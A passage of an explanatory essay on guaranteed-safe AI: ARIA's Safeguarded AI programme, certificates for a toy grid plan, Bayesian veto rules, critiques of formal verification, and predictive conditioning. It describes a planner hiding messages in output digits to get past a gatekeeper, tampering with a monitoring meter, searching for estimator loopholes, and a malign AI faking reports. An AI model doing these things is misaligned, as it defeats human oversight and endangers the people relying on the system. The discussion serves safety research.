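Ammann's programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder that has backed it with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the first author of the framework paper, designed the programme and ran it until 2026. Under the original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped that, if this worked, governments and companies would agree that powerful AI should reach the world only through a gatekeeper that checks the guarantees.

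ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's public page, contrasts the gatekeeper arrangement with the general-purpose chat window through which most people now use AI. Nobody talks to the powerful system. It produces a design or a controller for a defined task, along with a certificate, and the gatekeeper rejects anything that fails the check. One contributor to the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says the framework avoids direct conversation because it is for systems that may understand human psychology well enough to make such conversation unsafe.

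The programme had three technical areas. The first was to build a language for world models and specifications, with software to check certificates. In the second, a single non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. The third would apply the results to real operations, and ARIA named energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples. A plan like the winter one was fairly typical of what Dalrymple had in mind.

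Most of that has changed. In November 2025 he cancelled the machine-learning area shortly before applications closed. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so the skills he meant to pay for would probably arrive anyway. He had told a colleague that he would more likely than not choose no team, and the colleague asked why they didn't just stop.

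ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of funding for the physical applications, though existing projects could run to their end. It explains that the programme had rested partly on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which had proved false. Showing that a gatekeeper is much safer than open access matters less once open access already exists. Ammann, who took over as director in 2026, also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

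The money from the machine-learning area went into tools. Ammann's thesis describes a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, continuous physics, chance and neural networks. The language is meant to express both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. She compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use. A kind of database for proofs would accompany the language. An AI agent could store a theorem there only if its proof passed a check, and many agents could try different approaches at once. Other teams are working on ways for people to read and question what the agents produce, and on how the people affected by a specification might have a say in it.

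The applications are now in cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of production-grade software and hardware, including systems that contain AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android phones. Under the rolling call that followed, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of attackers tries to break each verified system.

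The programme ends in 2027, and the results ARIA reports from its physical side are mostly groundwork. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. That is sensible preparation but a long way from a certified controller. In the discussion mentioned above, a defender of the framework granted that there were "not yet compelling demonstrations" and argued that researchers had never promised any so soon, since the plan was to sort out the concepts first and wait for AI to make the proofs easier to produce.

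ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and cyber defence is urgent. The change also moved the programme to the area where its world models are easiest to write. A program's behaviour follows from published rules, much as a game of Go does, but there are no published rules for how a power grid will behave on a cold night in January. Ammann still lists grid modelling and the scheduling of power stations among possible later applications, so ARIA has only postponed this harder test.

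### What machine proof makes cheaper

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof with a small, trusted core called a kernel. An AI system can therefore guess freely at steps, because the kernel rejects any that do not follow. Dalrymple points out that this makes proof a good task for training AI. A proof has to cover all cases, so it is much harder to cheat on than a set of tests, which a program may pass by exploiting gaps.

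Ammann's reading list includes two of the results that made people take the prospect seriously. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained on millions of problems that another model had translated into formal language. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (Ren et al., 2025) proved 88.9 percent of a standard set of school competition problems and 49 of 658 problems from a much harder university contest. Both results predate the latest models, so they don't show the current state of machine proof.

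Proving a theorem that somebody has stated clearly in a few lines is also easier than proving a whole operating system correct. For software, Ammann cites a trial in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, work that would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. She argues that the ability to verify code has not kept pace with the ability to write it. In late 2026, ARIA's eight projects are still testing whether AI can close that gap for systems that people depend on.

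Even if it can, and the 20 person-years for seL4 shrink to a weekend, somebody would still have to read the 4,900 lines of specification and decide whether they describe the right kernel. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, the things people have to trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

Automatic formalisation, the translation of ordinary language into formal statements, helps with drafting the specification. AlphaProof's training depended on it, and a network can learn from proving or refuting even a mistranslated exercise. But if a safety specification is mistranslated, the result is a valid proof of the wrong property. A kernel cannot catch this error because it checks the proof only against the formal statement. Shuvendu Lahiri's *Intent formalization* (2026) calls the problem a grand challenge in its subtitle.

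The world model benefits least from AI assistance. AI can quickly draft the equations for a power grid and look for contradictions between them. But finding out whether power stations and imports tend to fail together in severe cold requires data from past cold nights. There may have been only a handful of those, and faster proof search does not provide more data.

### A certificate for the winter plan

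Ammann thinks that directly proving the stability of a grid run by a neural network may be too difficult, and she suggests using certificates instead. A certificate is a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the desired property. Finding one may take a lot of computing, but checking it takes little. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the height can only decrease, the ball must end up near the bottom. For systems that involve chance, a similar function can bound the probability of disaster.

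A toy version of the winter plan, again with invented numbers, shows how this works. The night lasts eight hours, and in each hour the grid is in one of three states. In the first, it is normal. In the second, it is strained because a large power station has failed and the reserve is running down. In the third, the hospital has been without power for more than an hour, which counts as final. The controller must keep the probability of reaching the third state during the night at or below 0.1 percent.

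Take first the theory that power stations and imports fail independently. Each hour, a normal grid has a 0.1 percent chance of becoming strained. A strained grid has a 50 percent chance of recovering, a 2 percent chance of leaving the hospital dark and a 48 percent chance of staying strained. The planner submits a certificate that gives each state a danger score: 0 for normal, 0.05 for strained and 1 for dark. The verifier works out the expected score one hour later from each starting point:

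- from normal, 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005
- from strained, 0.02 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.044, which is less than 0.05
- from dark, 1, as before

So the expected score rises by at most 0.00005 an hour. It starts the night at 0 and is at most 0.0004 after eight hours. Since the dark state scores 1 and no state scores below 0, the probability of the dark state cannot exceed the expected score. The verifier has therefore proved that the hospital's risk is at most 0.04 percent, well within the limit. The exact risk in this small model is about 0.02 percent. The certificate overstates it somewhat, as is usual for a check that takes only three lines.

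Under the theory that severe cold strains the power stations and the neighbouring region together, a normal grid has a 0.8 percent chance of becoming strained each hour. A strained grid has a 20 percent chance of leaving the hospital dark, a 30 percent chance of recovering and a 50 percent chance of staying strained. From the strained state, the expected score is now 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225, far above that state's score of 0.05. The check fails, and the verifier can report where. No other choice of scores would make the plan pass, because the risk under this theory is about 2 percent, twenty times the limit.

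The verifier rejects the controller's plan if the set of models includes both theories. If the set includes only the theory of independent failures, she gets a certificate in which every step is correct. The result therefore depends on whether the set includes the cold-weather theory, which a person or a modelling system has to decide before the verifier starts. Admitting every proposed theory would not work either, because somebody can always propose one in which the plan ends in disaster, and then no plan would pass.

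A real certificate would have to cover many more than three states. The model would have to include the lines that feed the hospital, the backup generators, the hourly weather and the software that carries out the plan. The limit might also be relative, as in Ammann's example of a bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. A grid operator cannot do nothing, so the usual reserve would have to be the baseline. The verifier would then have to bound the hospital's risk under both plans and show that the difference is small.

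Some gaps in a model can be caught while the system is running. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a monitor that checks whether events still match the model, and a backup controller that takes over if they don't, with a certificate for the combination. On the grid, the monitor might detect at three in the morning that imports are falling short in a way the model treats as nearly impossible. The old gas units shut down before midnight, and if they need six hours to restart, the obvious backup of returning to the usual reserve won't be available in time. The verifier would have to prove that the backup works from every state in which the monitor might call for it. That could mean keeping the units warm, which would use up part of the plan's savings.

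### Whether anyone can write the specification

The hospital specification is easy to write partly because it leaves so much out. A plan could satisfy it by sending every power cut to the other districts. The operator could add those districts, people who depend on medical equipment at home, and the water pumps to the specification, but each addition needs its own threshold and its own part of the world model.

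Critics of the framework doubt that the list can be long enough to be safe and still be short enough to write. Their hardest examples concern influence on people, because it is difficult to imagine a formula that lets a system change somebody's mind with a good argument but forbids it to manipulate them. Defenders largely accept this for general-purpose chatbots, but reply that much valuable work needs no such formula. For example, robots could install solar panels under rules against injuring animals or damaging buildings, and speak to people only from a fixed script. This is a fair answer, though limiting AI to such work would exclude much of what people now use it for.

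A system cautious enough to satisfy many possible specifications at once may have no acceptable action except to do nothing, or may steer the world onto a dull, least harmful course that nobody chose. Defenders of the framework think it is most likely to fail by producing a system that does nothing, which is certainly better than most failures. But doing nothing isn't an option on the grid, because someone has to set tonight's reserve.

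Even with a correct proof, a malicious planner could get around the gatekeeper by hiding messages in details that the specification ignores. A schedule for hundreds of generators at fifteen-minute intervals, for example, has many digits that could carry such messages. Defenders suggest training the planner to prefer simple outputs and penalising it for odd choices among equally good ones, which should remove most hidden messages. One critic answers that a system could also manipulate people by leaving things out. The critic thinks indirect manipulation would be very hard without adding much complexity, but also expects very capable systems to manage many very hard things, and doubts that this kind of safeguard fits the label "guaranteed safe".

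## Formal proof and calibrated probability as evidence of safety

Doubt about the word "guaranteed" is fair, because AI safety researchers use it for at least three claims. One is that a verifier can prove a plan is safe relative to a world model. Another is that a system can estimate the probability of harm by a method that would reach the right value with enough computing power or data. A third is that a theorem can limit how often training produces a dangerous system. The controller on the winter grid could have all three guarantees and still be badly wrong about the hospital.

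### What the guarantees leave unproved

Proofs about plans vary in strength. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes a proof that two subsystems never run at the same time from a proof that a component has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding a set temperature. Both proofs can be correct about the model even if the model is wrong about the world, and more work on the proof does not establish whether the model is accurate.

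A convergent estimate is weaker, as Ammann acknowledges, because at any given moment it may have missed an important possibility. More computing power, which the controller could rent before midnight, brings the estimate closer to the posterior probability. Only more data can bring the posterior closer to the truth, and then only if the true theory was under consideration. The controller couldn't get data from another twenty cold winters in time.

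For Scientist AI, the limit on dangerous training outcomes is C_bad × R_shell. This limit is useful evidence about the system, but it doesn't show whether a particular plan is safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from their theorem, so a Predictor with no hidden goal could still give the controller an estimate of a plan's risk that is far too low.

### One night, three theories

Suppose three theories about the winter night fit the data. In the first, power stations and imports fail independently. In the second, the cold strains the local stations and the neighbouring region at the same time. In the third, the cold also cuts the gas supply to several stations at once. The numbers are invented and replace those used for the plan so far.

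| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of a long hospital outage | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Shared cold | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| Gas shortage | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.008 |

The Bayesian average is the sum of the last column, 0.00889, or about 0.9 percent. That is nearly nine times the operator's limit of 0.1 percent, so the controller should refuse the plan. Nine-tenths of the risk comes from the gas-shortage theory, although that theory has only a 2 percent chance of being right.

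Now suppose she has a proof instead. It shows that if failures are independent, the chance of a long outage is at most 0.0001. There is a 10 percent chance that failures are not independent, and in that case the proof sets no limit, so she has to allow for the worst:

0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.10

The proof alone cannot exclude a 10 percent risk of the hospital losing power, even though the figure on the certificate is 0.0001. The actual risk may be lower than 10 percent.

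A better proof might establish a single limit of 0.01 under both independent failures and shared cold. The bound would then be 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1, or about 0.03. The gas shortage contributes 0.02 of that, which better proofs under the other two theories cannot reduce. If the verifier proved a separate, exact limit under each of the three theories, the weighted bound would equal the Bayesian average of 0.00889.

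The two methods therefore agree when the proof covers everything the average covers. The limit under each theory is easier to defend than the weights, because other people can check its proof line by line. The weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 come from the prior and the data, and no proof about the grid establishes them.

A system that only approximates the Bayesian average can underestimate the risk. If it drew 100 theories at random from this posterior, it would miss the gas shortage completely about 13 percent of the time. Its estimate would then be around 0.09 percent, just inside the limit, and the controller would probably accept the plan. The estimate would still converge on 0.89 percent with more samples, but she couldn't tell from the 0.09 percent alone that it hadn't converged yet.

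### Listening to the worst plausible theory

Averaging can also hide a correct warning. If the gas-shortage theory is true, the real risk is 40 percent, but the average is less than 1 percent. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose giving every sufficiently plausible theory a veto. One of the theories is assumed to be right, but no one knows which, so the way to be sure of not underestimating the danger is to use the highest risk estimate from any theory that is still credible.

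Their rule ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest and applies a cut-off, α. With w₁ as the largest weight, the theory in place i stays on the committee if

wᵢ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wᵢ)

The reported risk is the highest chance of harm under any remaining theory. For the shared cold theory, the weight divided by the running total is 0.08 / 0.98, or about 0.082. For the gas shortage theory, it is 0.02 / 1, or 0.02. Whether the plan is judged safe therefore depends on the cut-off.

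| Cut-off α | Theories that stay | Reported risk | With a limit of 0.1% | With a limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | All three | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.05 | Independent failures, shared cold | 1% | Refuse | Accept |
| 0.10 | Independent failures | 0.01% | Accept | Accept |

Every row uses the same data. At the operator's actual limit of 0.1 percent, the rule blocks the plan unless α is above 0.082. Under a looser limit of 2 percent, it would block the plan if α were 0.01 and allow it if α were 0.05.

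The theorem behind the rule shows how to choose α. Let p be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the chance of failure that people will tolerate. If α < δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported risk is never lower than the true probability of harm for any action. The proof assumes that the list of theories is finite or countable, that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that the posterior is calculated exactly. It does not assume that the world stays the same from one observation to the next.

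Bad luck in the data can lower the true theory's weight, but the reciprocal of that weight never rises on average. It behaves like the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. Such a price has at most a one in twenty chance of ever rising twentyfold, since otherwise you could expect to profit by buying at the start and waiting for the rise. In general, the true theory's weight has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ × p. The running total in the cut-off rule cannot exceed 1, so a theory stays on the committee as long as its weight is above α. If α < δ × p, the true theory therefore always stays on the committee with probability at least 1 − δ, and the highest reported risk is then at least as high as the risk under the true theory.

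In the grid example, suppose the true theory started with a prior of 0.10 and the operator tolerates a 5 percent chance that the rule fails. Then α must be below 0.005, which keeps all three theories and blocks the plan. At α = 0.05, the theorem would guarantee a success probability of less than one half, and at α = 0.10 it would guarantee nothing.

In practice nobody knows p. If each bit of a theory's length halves its prior, as it might in Scientist AI, a true theory only 100 bits long (about a dozen typed characters) starts with a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. An α small enough to keep that theory could also keep many far-fetched ones, and some of them may predict disaster whatever the controller does. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. One remedy they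 suggest is a mentor who shows the system what harmless behaviour looks like.

They also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. After enough data, it is safe to use the theory with the largest product of weight and harm, which in the grid example is the gas shortage. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and winter nights on a changing grid are not independent observations from a fixed source.

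### The rule in an experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the veto in a small simulated game. An agent chooses among ten slot machines whose payouts depend on a hidden pattern, one of 1,024 possibilities, and learns about the pattern from the rewards it receives. The agent seeks high rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold makes the machine explode and ends the game. A game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

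With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the Bayesian average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward.

Each pattern had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem offers no assurance once α exceeds about 0.001. A 95 percent assurance would need an α below 0.00005. The reported risk was too high, and so on the safe side, more often than the theorem guaranteed, but these overestimates were for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50 percent chance of an explosion, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The experiment supports the idea of a veto, but it gives little reason to prefer a veto to averaging at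 the settings where the agent gets much done.

The veto has a clearer advantage when a system could interfere with the evidence. Suppose the only record of outages is a meter at the hospital. One theory defines harm as the hospital losing power, and another defines it as the meter recording a loss. While the meter works, both theories predict the same observations, so data cannot distinguish between them. A planner could prevent the second kind of harm by disabling the meter. If α is small enough, both theories stay on the committee until the meter first fails. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering, provided the theory about the hospital also counts tampering as harm.

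### Small errors over many hours

A low risk per action can add up to a high risk over many actions. In the slot-machine game, even a guardrail with access to the hidden pattern allowed many explosions when its risk limit was 10 percent per action. If every action had a 10 percent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be about 93 percent.

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same reasoning to errors in a world model. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The plan then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

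(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the grid model has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong in any hour, a certificate for an eight-hour night holds with a probability of at least 99.2 percent. Over 120 such nights, or 960 hours, that lower limit falls to about 38 percent. To keep the model's contribution to the risk for a single night within the hospital's 0.1 percent, the hourly chance of error, ε, would have to be about one in 8,000. The formula gives only a lower limit because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but a proof about a long period still needs a very good model.

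One response is to prove less at a time. Ammann points out that with a backup controller, the verifier only has to show that, over the next two or so steps, the main controller will keep the system in a state from which the backup can recover. It doesn't have to prove that the main controller will be safe forever. This works well for a machine that can stop quickly, but with gas units that need six hours to restart, the verifier must again forecast most of the night.

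The formula also assumes that model errors are accidents that happen at some rate. An attacker, or a planner with aims of its own, would look for the hours when the model is wrong and act then, so ε would no longer be small for the steps that matter.

### The dispute over formal verification

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the descent through the atmosphere or the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer running the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20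 percent of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect verification would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

Dickson thinks advocates want AI systems that never fail in the physical world, which he considers unrealistic. This is a reasonable criticism of *Provably safe systems*, which promises that even a superintelligent machine can't do what is provably impossible. It is less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, who allow for uncertain models and limits on probabilities. But Dickson also argues that a weaker result is much less interesting, because a DNA synthesiser that makes a dangerous pathogen only 1 percent of the time still isn't safe.

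Ammann's main reply is that an inexact model can still support a proof, as long as it allows for everything that could really happen, even if it also allows for things that could not. Specialists call such a model a sound over-approximation. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be correct without predicting the exact temperature or requiring complete measurements of the starting conditions.

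The grid model could allow imports to be anything from zero to the line's full capacity, so the verifier would no longer need to predict what operators in the neighbouring region will decide. But the winter plan relies on those imports. A plan that has to work without them probably needs the full reserve, so the operator would get a sound proof only for the plan she was already using.

Biology is a harder case. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a precise simulation of a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann proposes avoiding a whole-body simulation by checking each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of the pairs could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect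 anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, a drawback Ammann accepts.

This is a much smaller problem than Dickson's, but it still requires a complete list of surface proteins and reliable predictions of how they interact with viral ones. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the biology that such proposals require to a thousand years of progress, and points out that much of the RNA in the human body is still unidentified. A commenter on Dickson's post defends a narrower aim, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That looks achievable, since a machine can compare an order with a list, but it would not stop a pathogen that nobody has listed.

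People are harder still to model. Ammann concedes that the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as the control of electrical grids, but not problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The combined electricity use of a million households is fairly predictable, but the behaviour of one tired grid operator may not be. A critic in the discussion of Ammann's reply asks how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model that allows every possible human reaction is sound, but almost no statement made to a person will pass verification against it.

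Another participant calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. The same critic supports monitoring AI systems while they run, but says monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That goes too far, because when a proof depends on a model, there is good reason to keep checking the model. But the objection to the word "guarantee" is fair, and "verified under stated assumptions" would be less misleading.

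Attackers can also exploit weaknesses that a proof doesn't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They suggest extending verification to the chips and sensors, and using devices that erase their secret keys if somebody tampers with them. To stop a planner from hiding messages in its output, Ammann would have the verifier prove that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the requirements. The planner could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But few real scheduling problems with hundreds of generators have a single acceptable answer, so the operator would first have to add rules until only one remained.

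### Whether the proof describes this machine

A correct proof about a machine's design may not apply to the physical machine in use. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the circuits match the design in the proof and contain no defects or back doors. People who use an AI system over the internet can't inspect the machine. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, together with tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that nobody has swapped the software, but not that the system is connected to the right network.

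A test environment can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer tests an AI system's hacking ability on a network that should contain only practice targets, but someone has misconfigured the network so that it also reaches the internet.

Suppose a verifier had certified before the test that nothing the system did could harm a real organisation. Its world model would have described the network as the developer planned it. Every step of the proof could be valid, and the system could still break into a real company, because the network in use differed from the one in the model. Proof search would not find this mistake, so somebody would have to check the network's configuration.

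Dalrymple and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is a real advantage, since an explicit statement that a test network is isolated might prompt someone to check. They also argue that an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity only if the world were predictable, so accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker because an accurate model might exist inside the dangerous AI, where a verifier cannot use it. A defender also has to guard against every plan that could work, while an attacker needs only one.

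### Calibration on events that almost never happen

Probabilities avoid some of these difficulties because they can include doubt about the model itself, but they still need checking, which is hard for rare events. A few hundred forecasts are enough for a reasonable test of calibration when the stated chance is 10 percent. If the stated chance of a long hospital outage is 0.01 percent, a few hundred nights would almost certainly contain no outage, and would probably contain none even if the true chance were ten times higher.

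After n independent trials without failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If each trial has a chance p of failure, the chance of n trials without any failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when p ≈ 3/n.

The operator needs about 3,000 nights without a long outage to support a limit of 0.1 percent a night in this way. That takes more than eight years if every night counts. If only cold, still nights are relevant and there are five each winter, it takes 600 years, and the grid will have changed by then. The same arithmetic applies to test environments. A developer who had run 100 evaluations without an incident could still not rule out an incident rate of 3 percent.

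Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. This is somewhat generous, because a car with a failure rate of exactly one in a million miles would have a 37 percent chance of producing the same record, and 95 percent confidence would take about three million miles. They add that the result depends on conditions staying the same. If other drivers get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the earlier record becomes weaker evidence of safety.

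When failures are too rare to measure directly, engineers often test the parts of a system separately. Suppose the hospital has two backup generators, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing to start. If the failures are independent, both generators fail together one time in a million. About 3,000 successful starts of each generator would support the one in 1,000 figure, while testing the pair directly would take three million trials. But the calculation depends on the failures being independent, and a night cold enough to thicken the fuel in one generator will probably thicken it in the other.

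We therefore need theory to guard against rare disasters, whatever form the final assurance takes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers helped bring the rate below 0.4 percent per decade by improving their theoretical understanding instead of waiting for more collapses.

### When the truth is missing, or someone is searching

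A Bayesian system can grow more and more confident in a wrong theory if the right one is not among those it considers. Bengio and colleagues note that, in the simple case of independent data, the posterior settles on whichever of these theories are closest to the truth in their overall predictions. A theory may be closest overall because it forecasts ordinary evenings very well, yet forecast very badly on the one night when the gas supply fails. More computing power would only bring the system closer to the same wrong theory.

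The Bayesian prior therefore serves much the same purpose as the set of models in a proof. In both cases someone has to think of the gas shortage, or build a system that finds it. The prior is less restrictive because it can include a vast range of theories at low weight, whereas every model that enters a proof can block the plan. But low weights bring back the problem of approximation. Bengio and colleagues say that it is much harder to work out which theories to include than to approximate the posterior, and an approximate system is quite likely to miss the low-weight theories that matter most for safety.

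Errors of this kind are more dangerous when a strong agent chooses the plans. Suppose a guardrail badly underestimates the risk of one plan in every 1,000. An operator who submits a single ordinary plan has a 0.1 percent chance of meeting the error. A planner that tries 1,000 different plans has a 63 percent chance of generating at least one whose risk is badly underestimated. The planner then keeps the plan with the highest predicted savings among those that pass. If such a plan is both cheap and dangerous because it cuts the reserve too far, the planner will tend to keep it, even if it intends no harm. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the estimator. Their theorem assumes an exact posterior, which has no calculation errors for an agent to find.

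Formal proof has an advantage here because a correct checker rejects every false proof, however many a planner submits. But the planner can still search for plans that are safe in the model and dangerous outside it, since a proof rules out errors in the calculation but not in the assumptions.

### Sets of models as a middle way

Engineers may disagree about the weights themselves when they assess the grid. One might give the gas-shortage theory 5 percent while another thinks it is nonsense, and there may be too little evidence to settle the matter. Averaging hides this Knightian uncertainty by replacing it with a single number. The formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows a world model to return a set of one or more probability distributions for each state and action.

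Suppose the engineers agree only that the weight of the gas-shortage theory lies between 0 and 5 percent, with the rest divided between the other theories in the same proportion as before. The hospital's risk then lies between about 0.09 percent, which is just inside the operator's limit, and 2.1 percent, which is far outside it. A cautious rule applies the limit to the upper figure, which rules out the plan. To bring that figure within the limit, the engineers would have to reduce the greatest credible weight of the gas-shortage theory to about one in 4,300. Calling the gas network might help them do this more than another week of computing would.

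This is more cautious than a single average but less pessimistic than using the most pessimistic theory's estimate, which would be 40 percent as soon as the set included the gas shortage. The same model can use ordinary probabilities for equipment with long failure records and a range for imports that depend on somebody's decision. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend sets for human behaviour in particular, because an accurate model of a person would be too complicated for anyone to read. The verifier would have to show that the plan is acceptable for every behaviour in the set. The theories in a set can differ in their definitions of harm as well as in their predictions.

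Someone still has to choose the set, and it may leave out the case that matters. To allow for this, the operator could reserve some probability for "none of the above" and assume the worst if it happens, but this would raise the hospital's risk by almost the same amount. To stay within a limit of 0.1 percent, she would have to claim that her theories are at least 99.9 percent likely to include the right one.

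## Predictive conditioning: using a pretrained language model as a predictor

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and only later train it to be a helpful assistant. Those documents probably describe more ways for a power grid to fail than any operator could list. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating the pretrained model as a predictor of what somebody would observe. Users would get useful work out of it by choosing what it has to predict, such as a research paper by very capable human authors.

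### Choosing what the model predicts

Hubinger and colleagues compare the collection of training text to a camera. Events in the world affect what people write, some of that writing reaches the internet, and a developer gathers and filters it. A model that predicts this text well needs some representation of the world that produced it. A prompt acts as a condition, so given the first page of a research paper, the model predicts what would come next in a world where that page existed. To predict a project's results a year after the start described in a prompt, the model has to infer roughly what the researchers would have done in between.

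Small changes to the condition can greatly change the prediction. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a model from OpenAI, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model continued with an explanation that no single solution exists, which is probably how a document with that title would continue. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, a research organisation that works on the problem, the continuation at least claimed to present a solution, though such a document may not actually solve the problem.

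A prompt can condition the model only on observations, such as a document reporting that the hospital kept its power, and not on the fact that the hospital kept its power. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding more observations, such as independent reviews, until the intended situation is the most likely explanation for all of them. They also suggest labelling training text with its date and web address, so that a user can ask for a page from a particular site on a particular day.

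For the winter plan, the controller could give the model the plan, the weather forecast and the heading of an incident review dated two months later. The continuation might usefully describe a gas shortage that nobody had considered. But she could not use it to judge how likely a shortage is, since people write incident reviews only after incidents.

To estimate the probability, she needs a document that will exist whatever happens, such as the grid's log for the following morning. She could have the model write that log 300 times and count the versions in which the hospital lost power for more than an hour. If the model's probability were 0.89 percent, the average over the three theories about the night, she would expect about three such logs, with a 7 percent chance of finding none.

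### When the likeliest author is an AI

The AI system that made the plan may also write the grid's log. The language model would then predict what that system would write, even if it is a false report that nothing went wrong.

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to illustrate the general problem. The record of an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. The same change could happen in research, so the better the paper a user asks for, the more likely the model is to predict an AI author. If that author is a misaligned AI trying to manipulate its readers, even a rough imitation of its writing could be dangerous.

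For example, to use invented numbers, suppose the model gives human researchers a one in a million chance of solving some very hard problem within a year. It also gives a one in 10,000 chance that a malign AI already exists and will publish something that looks like a solution. If the prompt then says that a solution has appeared, the odds are 100 to 1 that the malign AI wrote it. Adding more evidence to the prompt may not help, because a capable enough AI could have faked that too.

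Hubinger and colleagues consider eight countermeasures, none of which they regard as a complete answer.

| Countermeasure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a machine can check | Few useful answers take this form |
| Condition on events that slow AI down, such as the loss of chip factories | A malign AI might already exist |
| Train on old data and predict only the past | This gives up much of the data and many useful questions |
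| Condition on developers building AI by safer methods | Somebody must already know which methods are safer |
| Ask the model which conditions to use | The answer may itself be a prediction of an AI's text |
| Split the work into many short, separate predictions | Each prediction may add another chance of a malign author |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some may get through, and an AI could persuade people to write for it |
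| Ask for less | Work beyond human ability stays out of reach |

The weakness of splitting the work also applies to the 300 logs. If each log had an independent one in 1,000 chance of imitating a malign AI, the chance that at least one did would be 26 percent. The controller could instead ask for the log of a night in 2010, when an AI author would have been very unlikely, and specify the same weather and plan. But the grid had different power stations in 2010, so the answer might not apply to her grid.

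The last countermeasure proposed by Hubinger and colleagues is to use the method only for work that some group of highly capable people could do in a reasonable time, such as five years. A user would try increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the results stopped improving, since asking for more would add danger without adding quality. They hope the resulting research would help people align later, more capable systems. That is a reasonable use for a temporary method, but it depends on developers stopping at the limit even when a competitor might not.

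### Predictions that affect their own outcome

A model's prediction can also change the event it predicts, as the published forecasts did in the oracle's toy market. Hubinger and colleagues worry that when several predictions would each come true if published, a model might favour those that make the world easier to predict, including ones that lead to people's deaths, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

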